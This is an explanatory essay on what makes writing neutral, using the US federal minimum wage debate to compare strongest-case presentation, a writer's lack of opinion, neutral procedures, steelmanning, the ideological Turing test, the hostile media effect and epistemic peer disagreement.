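# What makes an article neutral: giving every side its strongest case or taking no side

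## Neutral articles, neutral writers and neutral procedures

Neutral writing about a disputed question favours none of the competing answers. Encyclopedias, news organisations and companies that build AI systems all call it an aim, but they disagree about what it requires. Some hold that a neutral article gives every relevant viewpoint its best arguments. Others hold that its writer has no opinion on the matter, or at least shows none. Still others judge neutrality by how the article was produced, for instance by whether the rules treated every contributor alike. An article can meet one of these standards and fail the rest.

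### One question, five paragraphs

Should the United States raise its federal minimum wage, the lowest hourly pay that national law allows for most jobs? The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, pressed the incoming Congress to do so in November 2026, in *The new Congress can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*. Suppose that five writers each have one paragraph for the question. The most cautious of them prints only what nobody disputes:

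> The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour and has not changed since 2009. Thirty states have set a higher one. In 2026 Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed raising the federal minimum to $25.

The $7.25 comes from *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online tool from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress. The count of states comes from National Memo's *Good Policy Meets Good Politics* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of a rise, and Murphy's figure from CAI's *Murphy proposes largest federal minimum wage increase in U.S. history* (2026). No party to the dispute could object to any of these sentences, and in that sense the paragraph is neutral, but it doesn't explain why anybody disagrees. The choice of facts can also still favour one side. The National Memo piece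 notes that the federal minimum has never before gone so long without a rise. A supporter of a rise would want the paragraph to include that fact, while an opponent would prefer the count of thirty states.

Another writer gives both cases:

> Supporters of a rise, including Murphy, say a full-time job should cover a worker's bills. They also say many employers have the power to hold wages down and could pay more without cutting staff. California set a $20 minimum at large fast-food chains in 2024. The economist Arindrajit Dube estimated in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (2026) that pay then rose by about 7 percent and employment hardly changed. Opponents reply that employers buy less labour when it costs more, and that the loss falls on the workers supporters want to help. The economists David Neumark and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez applied the methods of Dube's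 side to the same data in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (2026) and found significant job losses, especially in restaurants.

Strongest-case presentation means setting out each relevant viewpoint with its best arguments and evidence, without saying which is right. This takes more work than it seems to, because the writer has to explain, for example, the mechanism behind the claim about employers' power. *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that some employers cannot hire one more worker without also paying their existing workers more, so they hire fewer people. A legal minimum that already sets everyone's pay can remove that extra cost, and employment can then rise. A writer who left this out would make supporters seem to have overlooked supply and demand.

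A moderate might try this:

> Some people would leave the minimum at $7.25 and others want $25. The reasonable answer lies in between: $15, rising with inflation afterwards.

The tone is mild, but the writer has just recommended a law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, proposed the same law in June 2025, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Welch Introduce Legislation to Increase Federal Minimum Wage to $15* (2025). The reporters Matthew Choi and Riley Beggin count 33 Democratic senators behind a rival $17 bill, while the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley sponsors bill to raise federal minimum wage to $15* quotes a Republican congressman, Eric Burlison, who would repeal the minimum wage altogether. An earlier compromise, a $10 minimum from Senators Mitt Romney and Tom Cotton, was also disputed. *Are Democrats All or Nothing for a $15 Minimum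 Wage?*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said it would "in effect split the difference". The Economic Policy Institute's paper *Chump change* objected that 27 million workers would get no raise.

The midpoint also changes when the proposals at either end change. Halfway between $7.25 and $15, the figure most Democrats wanted at the time of the Romney–Cotton plan, is about $11. Halfway between $7.25 and Murphy's $25 is about $16, and halfway between Burlison's zero and Murphy's $25 is $12.50. These midpoints differ only because the proposals differ, and the differences provide no information about workers or employers. A writer who prefers a midpoint has to argue for it, as for any other position.

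The shortest of the five paragraphs is a confession:

> The writer of this article has read the research on both sides and has no opinion on whether Congress should raise the minimum wage.

Here the writer is neutral in the sense of having, or at least showing, no opinion on the disputed question. If the confession is sincere, the writer has also suspended judgement, which means they have considered the question and neither believe nor disbelieve an answer to it. The reader learns about the writer but not about the minimum wage.

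The last writer follows the evidence to a conclusion:

> Congress should raise the minimum wage. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) collects the research. In the median of 72 journal studies, job losses cancelled only about 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings. As a group, the affected workers gain much more than they lose.

This text takes a side, but the writer may have chosen that side fairly. If the same writer would have reached the opposite verdict had the figures been worse, the verdict has a claim to objectivity, which means deciding what to believe or report by evidence and method rather than preference. Some journalists think readers need objectivity more than neutrality. According to the moderator of a debate at Open to Debate, the reporter Christiane Amanpour has argued for reporting that is "truthful, not neutral".

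Economists also disagree about method, which complicates the verdict on wages. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez re-examined an influential 2019 study by Dube and three colleagues, which had compared states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not and had found no loss of jobs. That study divided the number of jobs by each state's current population. If a state loses 1 percent of its jobs and 1 percent of its people, the ratio doesn't change, so the result doesn't show the lost jobs. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez used a fixed population instead, they found significant losses. But the original choice has some merit, as City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) points out, because if people left the state for unrelated reasons, nobody should blame the minimum wage for the jobs that went with them. So two objective writers could report different effects on jobs.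 They could also agree on the 13 percent and still disagree about the law, since some people lose all their pay while others get a raise.

### Text, writer and procedure

Neutrality can belong to a text, to its writer or to the procedure that produced it, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Tom Rosenstiel, a scholar of journalism, described a similar confusion over the word "objectivity" in an interview with Poynter (2023), a journalism institute. In the dictionary sense, it describes a person who has no point of view. Academics use the word for a process, such as the scientific method, that corrects for the biases everyone has. Journalists then added a sense about presentation, which in practice meant sounding neutral and never writing "I". This is much less demanding than presenting every side's strongest case, since a writer can keep a flat, impersonal tone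 while leaving out half the arguments.

A neutral procedure is easier to overlook than a neutral article or writer. An editor could send every draft on the minimum wage to two economists, one from each camp, and publish only what both accept. Neither economist would be neutral, but the procedure would treat them alike. Joseph Reagle, who studies Wikipedia, asked in a 2006 talk whether "neutrality" refers to the platform, the processes, the policies, the people, the practices or the articles, according to notes in Joho the Blog's *Joseph Reagle* (2006). His *Good Faith Collaboration* pairs two Wikipedia norms, "neutral point of view" toward claims and "good faith" toward contributors. A review in Jotwell describes the first as privileging no version of the truth and the second as privileging no person.

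An even-handed procedure can produce a one-sided result. Larry Sanger (2015), a co-founder of Wikipedia, describes a publication that receives more papers on one side of a debate and prints them in the proportion in which they arrive. The editors have treated every author alike, but readers will still see one side looking better than the other, so Sanger denies that the publication is neutral.

### Sanger's definition

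Sanger wrote this essay for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. His definition, which is about texts, has three requirements. The writer must take no position, whether left, right or moderate, on any disputed issue the text mentions. The writer must present all the main views sympathetically, "according to their best, most convincing arguments, evidence, and representatives". And each view must get an equitable, though not necessarily equal, amount of space. Sanger adds two practical tests. Readers should be unable to tell which side the writer is on, and each side should agree that the text represents it fairly.

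Of the five paragraphs, only the one that presents both cases comes close to passing. The midpoint and verdict paragraphs fail the first requirement because they assert something controversial about the minimum wage. The bare-facts and confession paragraphs avoid this, but they fail the second requirement because they leave out the competing views.

Sanger then separates neutrality from objectivity. Objectivity, like rationality and scientific method, concerns how people arrive at beliefs, while neutrality is "a standard of exposition", a way of writing. A person can have either without the other. In Sanger's example of measles vaccination, a writer who follows the science will say that children should be vaccinated, but one who is neutral with respect to American society will only report that a very large majority of doctors and scientists strongly advise it and that about 9 percent of the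 population thinks the vaccine unsafe. Sanger accepts this consequence, and in *Revive the original neutrality policy* later asked Wikipedia to take no side on divisive topics even where one side dominates academia.

The distinction holds for conclusions, since a writer can describe an argument well without believing it. Sanger's further claim that the two are fully independent is less convincing, because a writer who presents each side's best evidence has to judge which evidence is best. The 13 percent is an example. *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer, 2025), a later version of the same collection with 97 studies, lists the conditions for including a study. For instance, the study must compare places or groups in a way that resembles an experiment, and it must find that the minimum wage raised pay by a statistically significant amount. These rules are reasonable,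 since nobody can work out the jobs lost per dollar gained from a study that found no clear gain. But a writer who offers the 13 percent as the best evidence for a rise has already accepted them. Presenting each side's strongest case therefore takes a good deal of objectivity, even if the writer never states a conclusion.

Balance and impartiality also have distinct meanings. Balance is how an article divides space, prominence and quality of argument among viewpoints, which is part of what Sanger asks for. Impartiality means favouring no party or creed in one's work. In the Online News Association's *Impartial or point-of-view*, Tom Kent describes impartial reporters as people who generally conceal their political beliefs but may weigh the evidence, draw conclusions and give better-supported opinions more space. Weighing the evidence this way protects them from false balance, which is presenting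 viewpoints as comparable in support when the evidence for them is very unequal. An impartial reporter in Kent's sense could write that minimum wages eliminate few jobs if the evidence seemed good enough, whereas Sanger's neutral writer would have to attribute the claim to the economists who make it.

### Partisans who write neutrally, and undecided writers who do not

Because text and writer are separate, all four combinations of them can occur.

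| | The text favours no side | The text favours one side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The writer has taken a side** | A supporter of a $17 minimum sets out the opponents' best evidence as fully as the supporters' | An advocate prints only the figures that help the cause |
| **The writer is undecided** | A reporter with no opinion reads the research of both camps and presents both | A reporter with no opinion has one press release and repeats its figures |

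A reporter with no opinion can still write a slanted article by relying on one press release. In December 2023, CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) estimated that a $17 minimum wage would, on average, leave 0.7 million more people without jobs and 0.4 million fewer in poverty by 2029. Democrats on a House committee responded with *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023), which promised a raise for up to 19 million workers. They seem to have added the 8.9 million workers whom the bill would affect directly to another 9.7 million who earn slightly more, though CBO thought that many, but not all, of the second group would be affected. Senator Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, used the same estimate to say in a Senate HELP Committee statement that the bill would eliminate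 up to 1.4 million jobs, twice CBO's average figure. An undecided reporter with an hour to file and only one of these statements would slant the article toward whichever side's email arrived first.

Sanger remarks that anyone who has done much neutral writing has probably given a fair account of views they consider irrational. The City Journal column is a partial example of partisans writing neutrally, at least at the level of the publisher. The magazine is published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that one might expect to welcome evidence against the minimum wage. The columnist reports Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's findings with respect, but also explains Dube's reasoning, raises the possibility that jobs were already declining before the wage increases, and concludes that their paper will not be the final word. The column would not pass Sanger's test, since it begins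 by putting common sense on the side of job losses and later offers the columnist's own reading of the tables (a loss of around 1 percent). Still, a supporter of a higher minimum wage could find usable objections in it, which is more than either party's statement on the CBO report offers the other side.

A senator or a think tank can still legitimately argue for one side, because readers expect neutrality from only some kinds of text. Sanger lists straight news, encyclopedias and other reference works, and basic textbooks, and leaves out opinion pieces, documentaries, art and scholarly papers. On this account, people come to a reference work for facts, and they have reason to distrust facts from someone who is also trying to persuade them. A schoolbook has to serve families who disagree. A newspaper may print a labelled editorial for a $17 minimum wage as long as the editorial does not affect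 the news pages. Some journalists reject the expectation of neutrality even for news. The Online News Association describes a "point-of-view" model in which reporters start from their beliefs, and asks them to disclose those beliefs and honestly report the facts that count against them.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes answers, summaries and articles on request. If asked whether to raise the minimum wage, it can answer in any of the five forms above. People can again disagree about whether to look for neutrality in the answer, in any opinion the system has or shows, or in the procedure a company used to train it.

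## Presenting each side's strongest arguments

Someone who favours a $17 minimum wage and has to write the case against it needs to know how to do it well. Most of the advice comes from philosophers and debaters rather than editors, and the best-known version is John Stuart Mill's. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that a person who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". Such a person may have good reasons, which perhaps nobody has refuted, but without knowing the reasons on the other side they have no ground for preferring either opinion, and Mill thought that they should then suspend judgement. His argument rests on human fallibility. In the book's second chapter, *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he complains that everyone admits to being fallible in general but few take any precautions against it, and hearing the other side properly is one such precaution.

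Mill was writing about people who hold opinions, but his argument also applies to reference works, because a reader who has read only one side's case is in the same position, whether or not that case is right.

### Four steps

A writer should first find an able person who holds the view. Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and not only from their own teachers. For the case against raising the minimum wage, this means reading David Neumark rather than a summary of his work by somebody who wants a rise. The defenders on each side should also be of comparable ability. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), passes on Don Boudreaux's advice to compare intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers. An article that sets a labour economist against a talk-show host is unbalanced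 even if it quotes both accurately.

Quoting a side accurately does little to ensure that its case is presented fairly. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) distinguishes the straw man, which distorts an opponent's argument, from the "weak man", in which the critic refutes the worst argument the opponent actually made and implies that this defeats the whole position. In the paper's example, a supporter of local food gives several independent reasons for it, and the critic answers only the one about saving fuel. A third type, the "hollow man", is an invented argument that the critic attributes to a vague group, often with the words "some say". An encyclopedia writer can use all three while keeping an even tone.

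The next step is to state the view in terms that its defenders accept. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed this as a principle of debate, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised it as the first of "Rapoport's rules". The Marginalian (2014) quotes Dennett's version, in which the restatement should be so clear, vivid and fair that its target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then mentions any points of agreement and anything learned from the target before criticising. Dennett explains in *Follow Rapoport's Rules* that the target will by then think well of the critic and want to hear the rest. A neutral writer isn't criticising, so needs only the first rule. For example, "Opponents of a minimum wage rise put profits before people" breaks that rule, but "Opponents think a higher minimum wage would cost some of the lowest-paid workers their jobs"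 would probably satisfy it.

The writer then adds evidence and replies to objections. The evidence should be what a well-informed defender would choose, such as Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's recalculation with a fixed population, rather than one restaurant owner's complaint. Replies are needed because a case looks refuted if it stops at the first objection. Suppose a supporter points out that $7.25 an hour comes to about $15,000 a year for a full-time worker, and asks what opponents would do about it. Many opponents answer that Congress could expand the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system, which does not make hiring more expensive. Supporters reply that the credit lets employers pay less at taxpayers' expense. The exchange could continue for pages, so the writer has to end it somewhere, preferably after each side has answered the same number of objections.

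People often call this practice steelmanning, the opposite of building a straw man, but they use the word in two senses. Wikipedia's essay on writing for the opponent uses it for explaining a view clearly and fairly enough that its proponents agree the writer understands them. Others use it for improving the view. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) points out that Dennett's rule requires only that a writer state the view fairly. A writer who improves the view may present one that nobody holds.

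Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that people in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the first rule, and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort. But Muehlhauser also finds it very valuable when somebody does follow it, because it helps a newcomer quickly form an impression of the debate. Encyclopedias are written for such newcomers, so the effort is easier to justify there than in a journal.

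### Passing as a believer

Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test to check whether someone understands a view they reject. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass as a human in conversation, by having a person try to pass as a believer in that view. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this and suggested a contest. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

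Ordinary partisans do surprisingly well at writing as if they belonged to the other party. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a randomly assigned party, so about half had to pretend. Another 746 partisans each judged 16 of the statements as real or fake and earned a bonus for correct answers. According to Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, these readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly written by members of their own party. A statistical model sorted about 70 percent of the statements correctly, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that readers missed.

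For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people from opposite sides of three British disputes (Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism) and asked each to write three reasons for their own position and three for the other. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with individual reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the other side passed if people who held that view agreed with it about as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54 percent passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism. Under a stricter rule, which required raters to agree outright, only 32 percent of the vegans' reasons for not being vegan passed. The vegans were hardly to blame, because non-vegans rated even one another's reasons only 4.5 out of 7 on average.

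Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, got less encouraging results. Partisans did poorly when asked to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 American health care law. Mastroianni suggests that the choice of issue may explain the difference.

The successful experiments also tested something easier than presenting an opponent's strongest case. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that an opponent "might give", and deliberately not for good ones. They also removed sarcasm before anyone rated the reasons. For example, one participant described vaccine refusers as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement about becoming magnetic. Passing therefore shows that a writer can produce what the other side typically says, which may be a cliché.

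The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion (2014), argues that passing the test doesn't even show understanding. Smith copies out a paragraph from a website of the Austrian school of economics, admits to not understanding it, and bets that with a little rewording it would fool a follower of the school. Live questioning, which Caplan wanted and the experiments lacked, should catch some people who imitate a view without understanding it, though Smith thinks an ideology has few enough standard questions for someone to memorise the answers. A person can also understand a view and still fail. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to write as a liberal reports that most readers were unconvinced, and attributes this partly to using little aggressive rhetoric, which a neutral article doesn't need either. So the test is a good way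 to find out that a writer has misunderstood a view, but a writer who passes may still have left out the view's best arguments.

### Four meanings of "strongest"

Sanger asks for each view's "best, most convincing" arguments, as if these were the same. "Strongest" can mean at least four things, and a writer presenting the case for raising the minimum wage would choose different arguments under each meaning.

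| "Strongest" means | Argument it might select |
| --- | --- |
| Most persuasive | A mother of two works full time and sleeps in her car |
| Best supported | In the median of 72 studies, job losses cancelled only about 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings |
| Most representative of adherents | A full-time job should cover a worker's bills |
| Best constructible | Where employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum corrects a market failure, so even people who favour free markets should want one |

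Persuasiveness can't be the only criterion for a strong argument. The mother's story may well move more readers than a median does, but it would be just as moving if the writer had made it up. False figures can persuade readers too, as can true figures without their context. If only persuasiveness counted, the opponents' half of the article should print Senator Cassidy's figure for lost jobs and leave out CBO's lower average estimate. Misrepresenting the other side can also persuade readers. Younis describes a 2009 experiment by George Bizer and colleagues in which participants chose between two fictitious candidates for office. A straw man helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was in a distant state, but made no difference when they thought it was in their own.

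Choosing arguments by how well evidence supports them excludes the invented mother. But this test is harder to apply to the claim that a full-time job should cover a worker's bills, which is about fairness and which no study of employment could establish. If a writer drops the claim for that reason, supporters will say the article missed their point. Choosing the most representative arguments keeps the claim, but it also keeps any poor argument that is popular.

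The free-market argument in the last row combines a mechanism that supporters cite with a conclusion that few campaigners would draw. Mill approved of constructing arguments like this for views with no living defenders, and wanted critics of those views to imagine "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". When a view does have living defenders, improving their argument can mislead. Aikin and Casey call this the "iron man", and their best example is an interview in which a CBS journalist told the Republican congressman Eric Cantor that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor wrongly denied it. A blogger then accused the journalist of dishonesty and defended Cantor with a better argument than his own, that income tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. This made the journalist look wrong, although the claim about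 Reagan was accurate.

It seems best for a reference article to begin with the arguments that a view's able adherents actually make, and to choose among them by how well evidence and reasoning support them. For a moral argument, this means asking whether the conclusion follows and whether its defenders can answer the obvious objections. If the writer thinks of a better argument than any the adherents have made, the article can include it as long as it doesn't attribute the argument to them.

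### Sanger's four arguments

Sanger gives four reasons for writing this way and discusses one at greatest length: readers' autonomy, their ability to make up their own minds. Readers who see several views have to think in order to choose, and seeing each view at its best gives them the material to do so. Sanger argues that a writer who presents only one view in a text that readers expect to be neutral is using those readers as a means to the writer's own ends. Sanger compares the neutral writer to a judge in a jury trial, who lets both sides present their evidence and leaves the verdict to the jury.

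The jury comparison is weaker than it looks. Judges keep some evidence from juries because jurors might give it too much weight. Jurors may also listen for days, while a reader may spend five minutes on an article. Stating a conclusion may not be disrespectful, either. A patient who asks a doctor whether a vaccine is safe usually wants an answer and is still free to doubt it. Sanger's argument is most convincing for questions that the writer is no better placed to answer than the reader, such as how to weigh one worker's lost job against another's higher pay.

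The second argument is the Golden Rule. If an opponent were writing the encyclopedia article, you would want it to include the best arguments for your view, so you should include the best arguments for theirs. This works as a check on a particular draft. But the rule cannot settle which views an article should include or how much space each should get, because nearly everyone with an unusual theory would also like an encyclopedia to present it at its best.

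The third argument is that people who disagree can write an encyclopedia together if the text takes no side. This is partly why Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, adopted its neutrality policy. Sanger limits the argument to collaborative works. The argument also gives a better reason for avoiding conclusions than for including strong arguments, since editors who disagree could avoid conflict by deleting both sides' cases.

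The last argument, from reliability, is that neutral writing makes readers more likely to believe the truth. Sanger imagines five views on a question, each with the support of 20 percent of experts and a similar chance of being right. If an article advocates a wrong view, none of the readers who follow it will reach the truth, but if it presents all five, some readers may settle on the correct one.

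### When the reliability argument works

Sanger's example compares the neutral article with a one-sided article that happens to back a false view. A fair comparison must also include one-sided articles that happen to back the true view. An article that backs one of the five views at random is right one time in five, and then everyone who trusts it is right. An article that presents all five to readers who guess will lead about a fifth of them to the truth every time. On average, 20 percent of readers believe the truth in both cases. The neutral article does offer some protection against error, because somebody will always hold the true view and might later persuade the rest.

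To do better than this, readers have to be good at telling true views from false ones. Let *p* be the probability that the most likely view is true, and *q* the probability that a reader who has seen every case settles on the true view. A one-sided article for the most likely view gives readers the truth with probability at most *p*. The neutral article is therefore more reliable only if *q* is greater than *p*. In Sanger's example *p* is 20 percent, and readers need to do only slightly better than guessing.

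Suppose one view has a 95 percent chance of being true and the other four share the remaining 5 percent equally. For the reliability argument to hold, readers who see all five cases must pick the true view more than 95 percent of the time. If they split evenly among the five, only 20 percent will be right. Even if they split in proportion to the odds, with 95 percent choosing the favourite, about 90 percent will be right on average (0.95 × 0.95, plus a tiny amount for the other four). The argument therefore fails when one view is far more probable than the others, unless readers are excellent judges.

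Sanger could reply in two ways. The first is that the writer has to know which view is 95 percent likely, and writers are as fallible as anybody else. Sanger applies the argument only where people disagree about the truth, and sees nothing wrong with simply stating a truth that is known and uncontroversial. The second is that a neutral article can report how many experts take each side. Readers who learn that 95 percent of experts favour one view can adopt it without the writer telling them to. This saves much of the argument, but those readers succeed by trusting the experts, and the strongest arguments for the other four views help them little.

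### How readers respond to two strong cases

How large *q* is depends on how people treat evidence against their own opinions. In the classic experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read descriptions of two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. The psychologists varied which method went with which result. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted, and found fault with the other, a pattern called biased assimilation. At the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

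Later work has confirmed the first of these findings better than the second. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), participants again preferred the congenial study, but they moved apart mainly in their own reports of how their views had changed, and much less when their attitudes before and after were compared. For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They assigned the information at random, so they could measure its effect without relying on participants' own reports of change. People on both sides tended to move slightly toward the evidence they had read. Giving readers the other side's best evidence therefore doesn't usually push them further from that side. But readers do discount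 that evidence, so we have little reason to expect them to pick the true view 95 percent of the time.

Biased assimilation also affects Sanger's test that each side should find itself fairly represented. An opponent of the minimum wage who reads Dube's evidence will tend to think it weak, and may conclude that the writer has padded the supporters' case. Asking opponents whether the article states *their* case fairly is safer than asking them whether the whole article is balanced.

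Research on persuasion gives a reason to include replies to objections. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) found that two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the opposing arguments (a correlation of about 0.08) and slightly less persuasive if they only mentioned them (about −0.05). Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis had found the same pattern. These messages were advocacy and the effects are tiny, but they suggest how an apparently balanced article could favor one side. If the writer reports objections to both sides but replies from only one, the other side is left with the less persuasive kind of message, and its adherents could fairly complain.

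Some evidence should reassure writers who worry that fairness will make them less credible. Younis ran pre-registered experiments in which participants read exchanges about charitable giving. One speaker restated the other's position accurately, misrepresented it, or did not restate it. Misrepresenting the position made the speaker seem less trustworthy and their contribution less reasonable.

### Why both sides may call the same text hostile

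Robert Vallone, Ross and Lepper found a more serious problem for Sanger's test in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed 144 Stanford students the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian and Lebanese civilians in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7, on a scale from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour). Pro-Arab students also recalled more favourable than unfavourable references to Israel, while pro-Israeli students recalled the reverse. *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* (2011), by Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim, pooled 34 studies of this hostile media effect and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between partisanship and perceived bias.

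If partisans see hostility in even-handed coverage, a text could represent every side fairly and still fail a test that requires every side's agreement. Sanger partly allows for this, saying that a neutral text that doesn't satisfy everyone will tend to dissatisfy everyone equally. But equal dissatisfaction is weak evidence of neutrality, because an article that misstates both cases would also produce it. The Beirut experiment shows only that the two groups could not both have been right about the coverage, not that the coverage was fair.

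The effect also seems to depend on where people think a text will appear. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified food the same text, presented as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. Both sides saw a bias against themselves in the newspaper version, but not in the essay. Partisans may judge a newspaper more harshly because they worry about how it will influence other people.

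These results favour a narrower form of the test. An editor could show supporters of a higher minimum wage only the paragraph that states their case, mixed with paragraphs by real supporters and without naming the publication. As in Brand and colleagues' experiment, the paragraph would pass if they rated it as highly as the others. It would also help to ask them which argument is missing, since the editor can check a specific omission but can do little about a general feeling of hostility. For a whole article, an editor could stop requiring that everyone be satisfied and compare drafts by maximum equal approval. The editor would first rule out any draft that could gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, then choose the remaining draft that opposing sides approve of most equally.

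## Having no opinion, hiding it or declaring it

If readers can't agree on whether an article is fair, an editor may look at the writer instead. Many newspapers forbid their reporters to campaign, and many teachers won't tell a class how they vote. People who defend these practices often confuse having no opinion with showing none, though a writer can do either without the other.

### Suspended judgement

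*Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, by Sextus Empiricus, is the fullest ancient account of deliberately having no opinion. Sextus, who probably lived in the second or third century, describes scepticism not as a doctrine but as the ability to oppose any argument with an equally convincing one. The sceptic therefore suspends judgement, and unexpectedly becomes calm. Sextus compares this to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, gave up, threw a sponge at the picture and produced the foam by accident.

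The sceptic collects arguments much as the writer of a strongest-case article does, but the sceptic needs them to balance, while the writer has to accept that one case may turn out better than the other. When Sextus meets a theory he can't refute, he replies that there may be a good argument against it that nobody has found yet. Anyone can say this about any theory, so it gives us no information about the one in question, and an article on vaccines that relied on it would create false balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) reports that commentators disagree about whether someone who investigates this way is still looking for the truth.

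Sextus's sceptic has at least thought about both sides, and most philosophers would say that this separates suspending judgement from simply having no belief. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), Jane Friedman agrees that having no belief is not enough. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they were not agnostic about it. She argues that thinking about the question is not enough either. A reader might start to wonder whether Friedman's mother sat on a jury in 1970, but forget about it when the plumber calls. This reader has considered the question and believes neither answer, but has not reached a position on it. Nor is it enough to resist belief deliberately. Someone who is terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about how well spiders see, just to avoid thinking about them. Friedman concludes that an agnostic does have an opinion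 on the question, "a (roughly) neutral one".

Philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude agnosticism is. According to *Suspending is believing*, it is roughly the belief that one cannot yet tell. Whether or not that is right, evidence can make agnosticism more or less reasonable, so agnostics have to justify it as they would an opinion. A writer who has read the research on measles vaccines and has no opinion on whether they are safe has made a mistake. A critic could also ask the writer who confessed to having no opinion on the minimum wage which part is undecided. The dispute between Dube and Neumark gives that writer a fair reason to be unsure how many jobs a large increase would eliminate, but not whether a ten-cent increase would cause mass unemployment.

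Some journalists avoid forming opinions for professional reasons. Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of *The Washington Post*, stopped voting so that he wouldn't choose between candidates even in private. He adopted this rule before knowing who the candidates would be, whereas Sextus's sceptics suspended judgement because they found the opposing arguments equally strong. Downie's rule may still be sensible for an editor, but it doesn't mean that the candidates are evenly matched.

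### When equally good judges disagree

A writer who holds a view may have to reconsider it on learning that equally capable people reject it. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Thomas Kelly (2006) uses the term for people who are equally intelligent, honest and thorough, and who have seen the same evidence and arguments.

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have been right equally often over many dinners, neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

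Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and defends it by describing what would follow from rejecting it. Suppose two people who consider themselves equally good judges watch many close horse races, and each may be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagree. Each could then conclude that the other makes most of the mistakes, without ever finding out which horse won. Elga thinks this is absurd, because disagreement alone can't show who is the better judge.

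The idea is easy to apply when people express their confidence as a number. Suppose two economists have read the same studies, and one is 80 percent confident that a $17 minimum wage would noticeably reduce employment, while the other is 20 percent confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 percent:

(0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5

At that point they are agnostic. But if the second economist had started at 40 percent, the two would have met at 60 percent and still thought job losses more likely than not. Three economists at 90, 90 and 10 percent would average about 63 percent. So giving everyone equal weight doesn't always lead people to suspend judgement.

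Averaging also only approximates Elga's rule. Elga asks how likely you would have thought yourself to be right before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you think each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can reasonably stick with $28.

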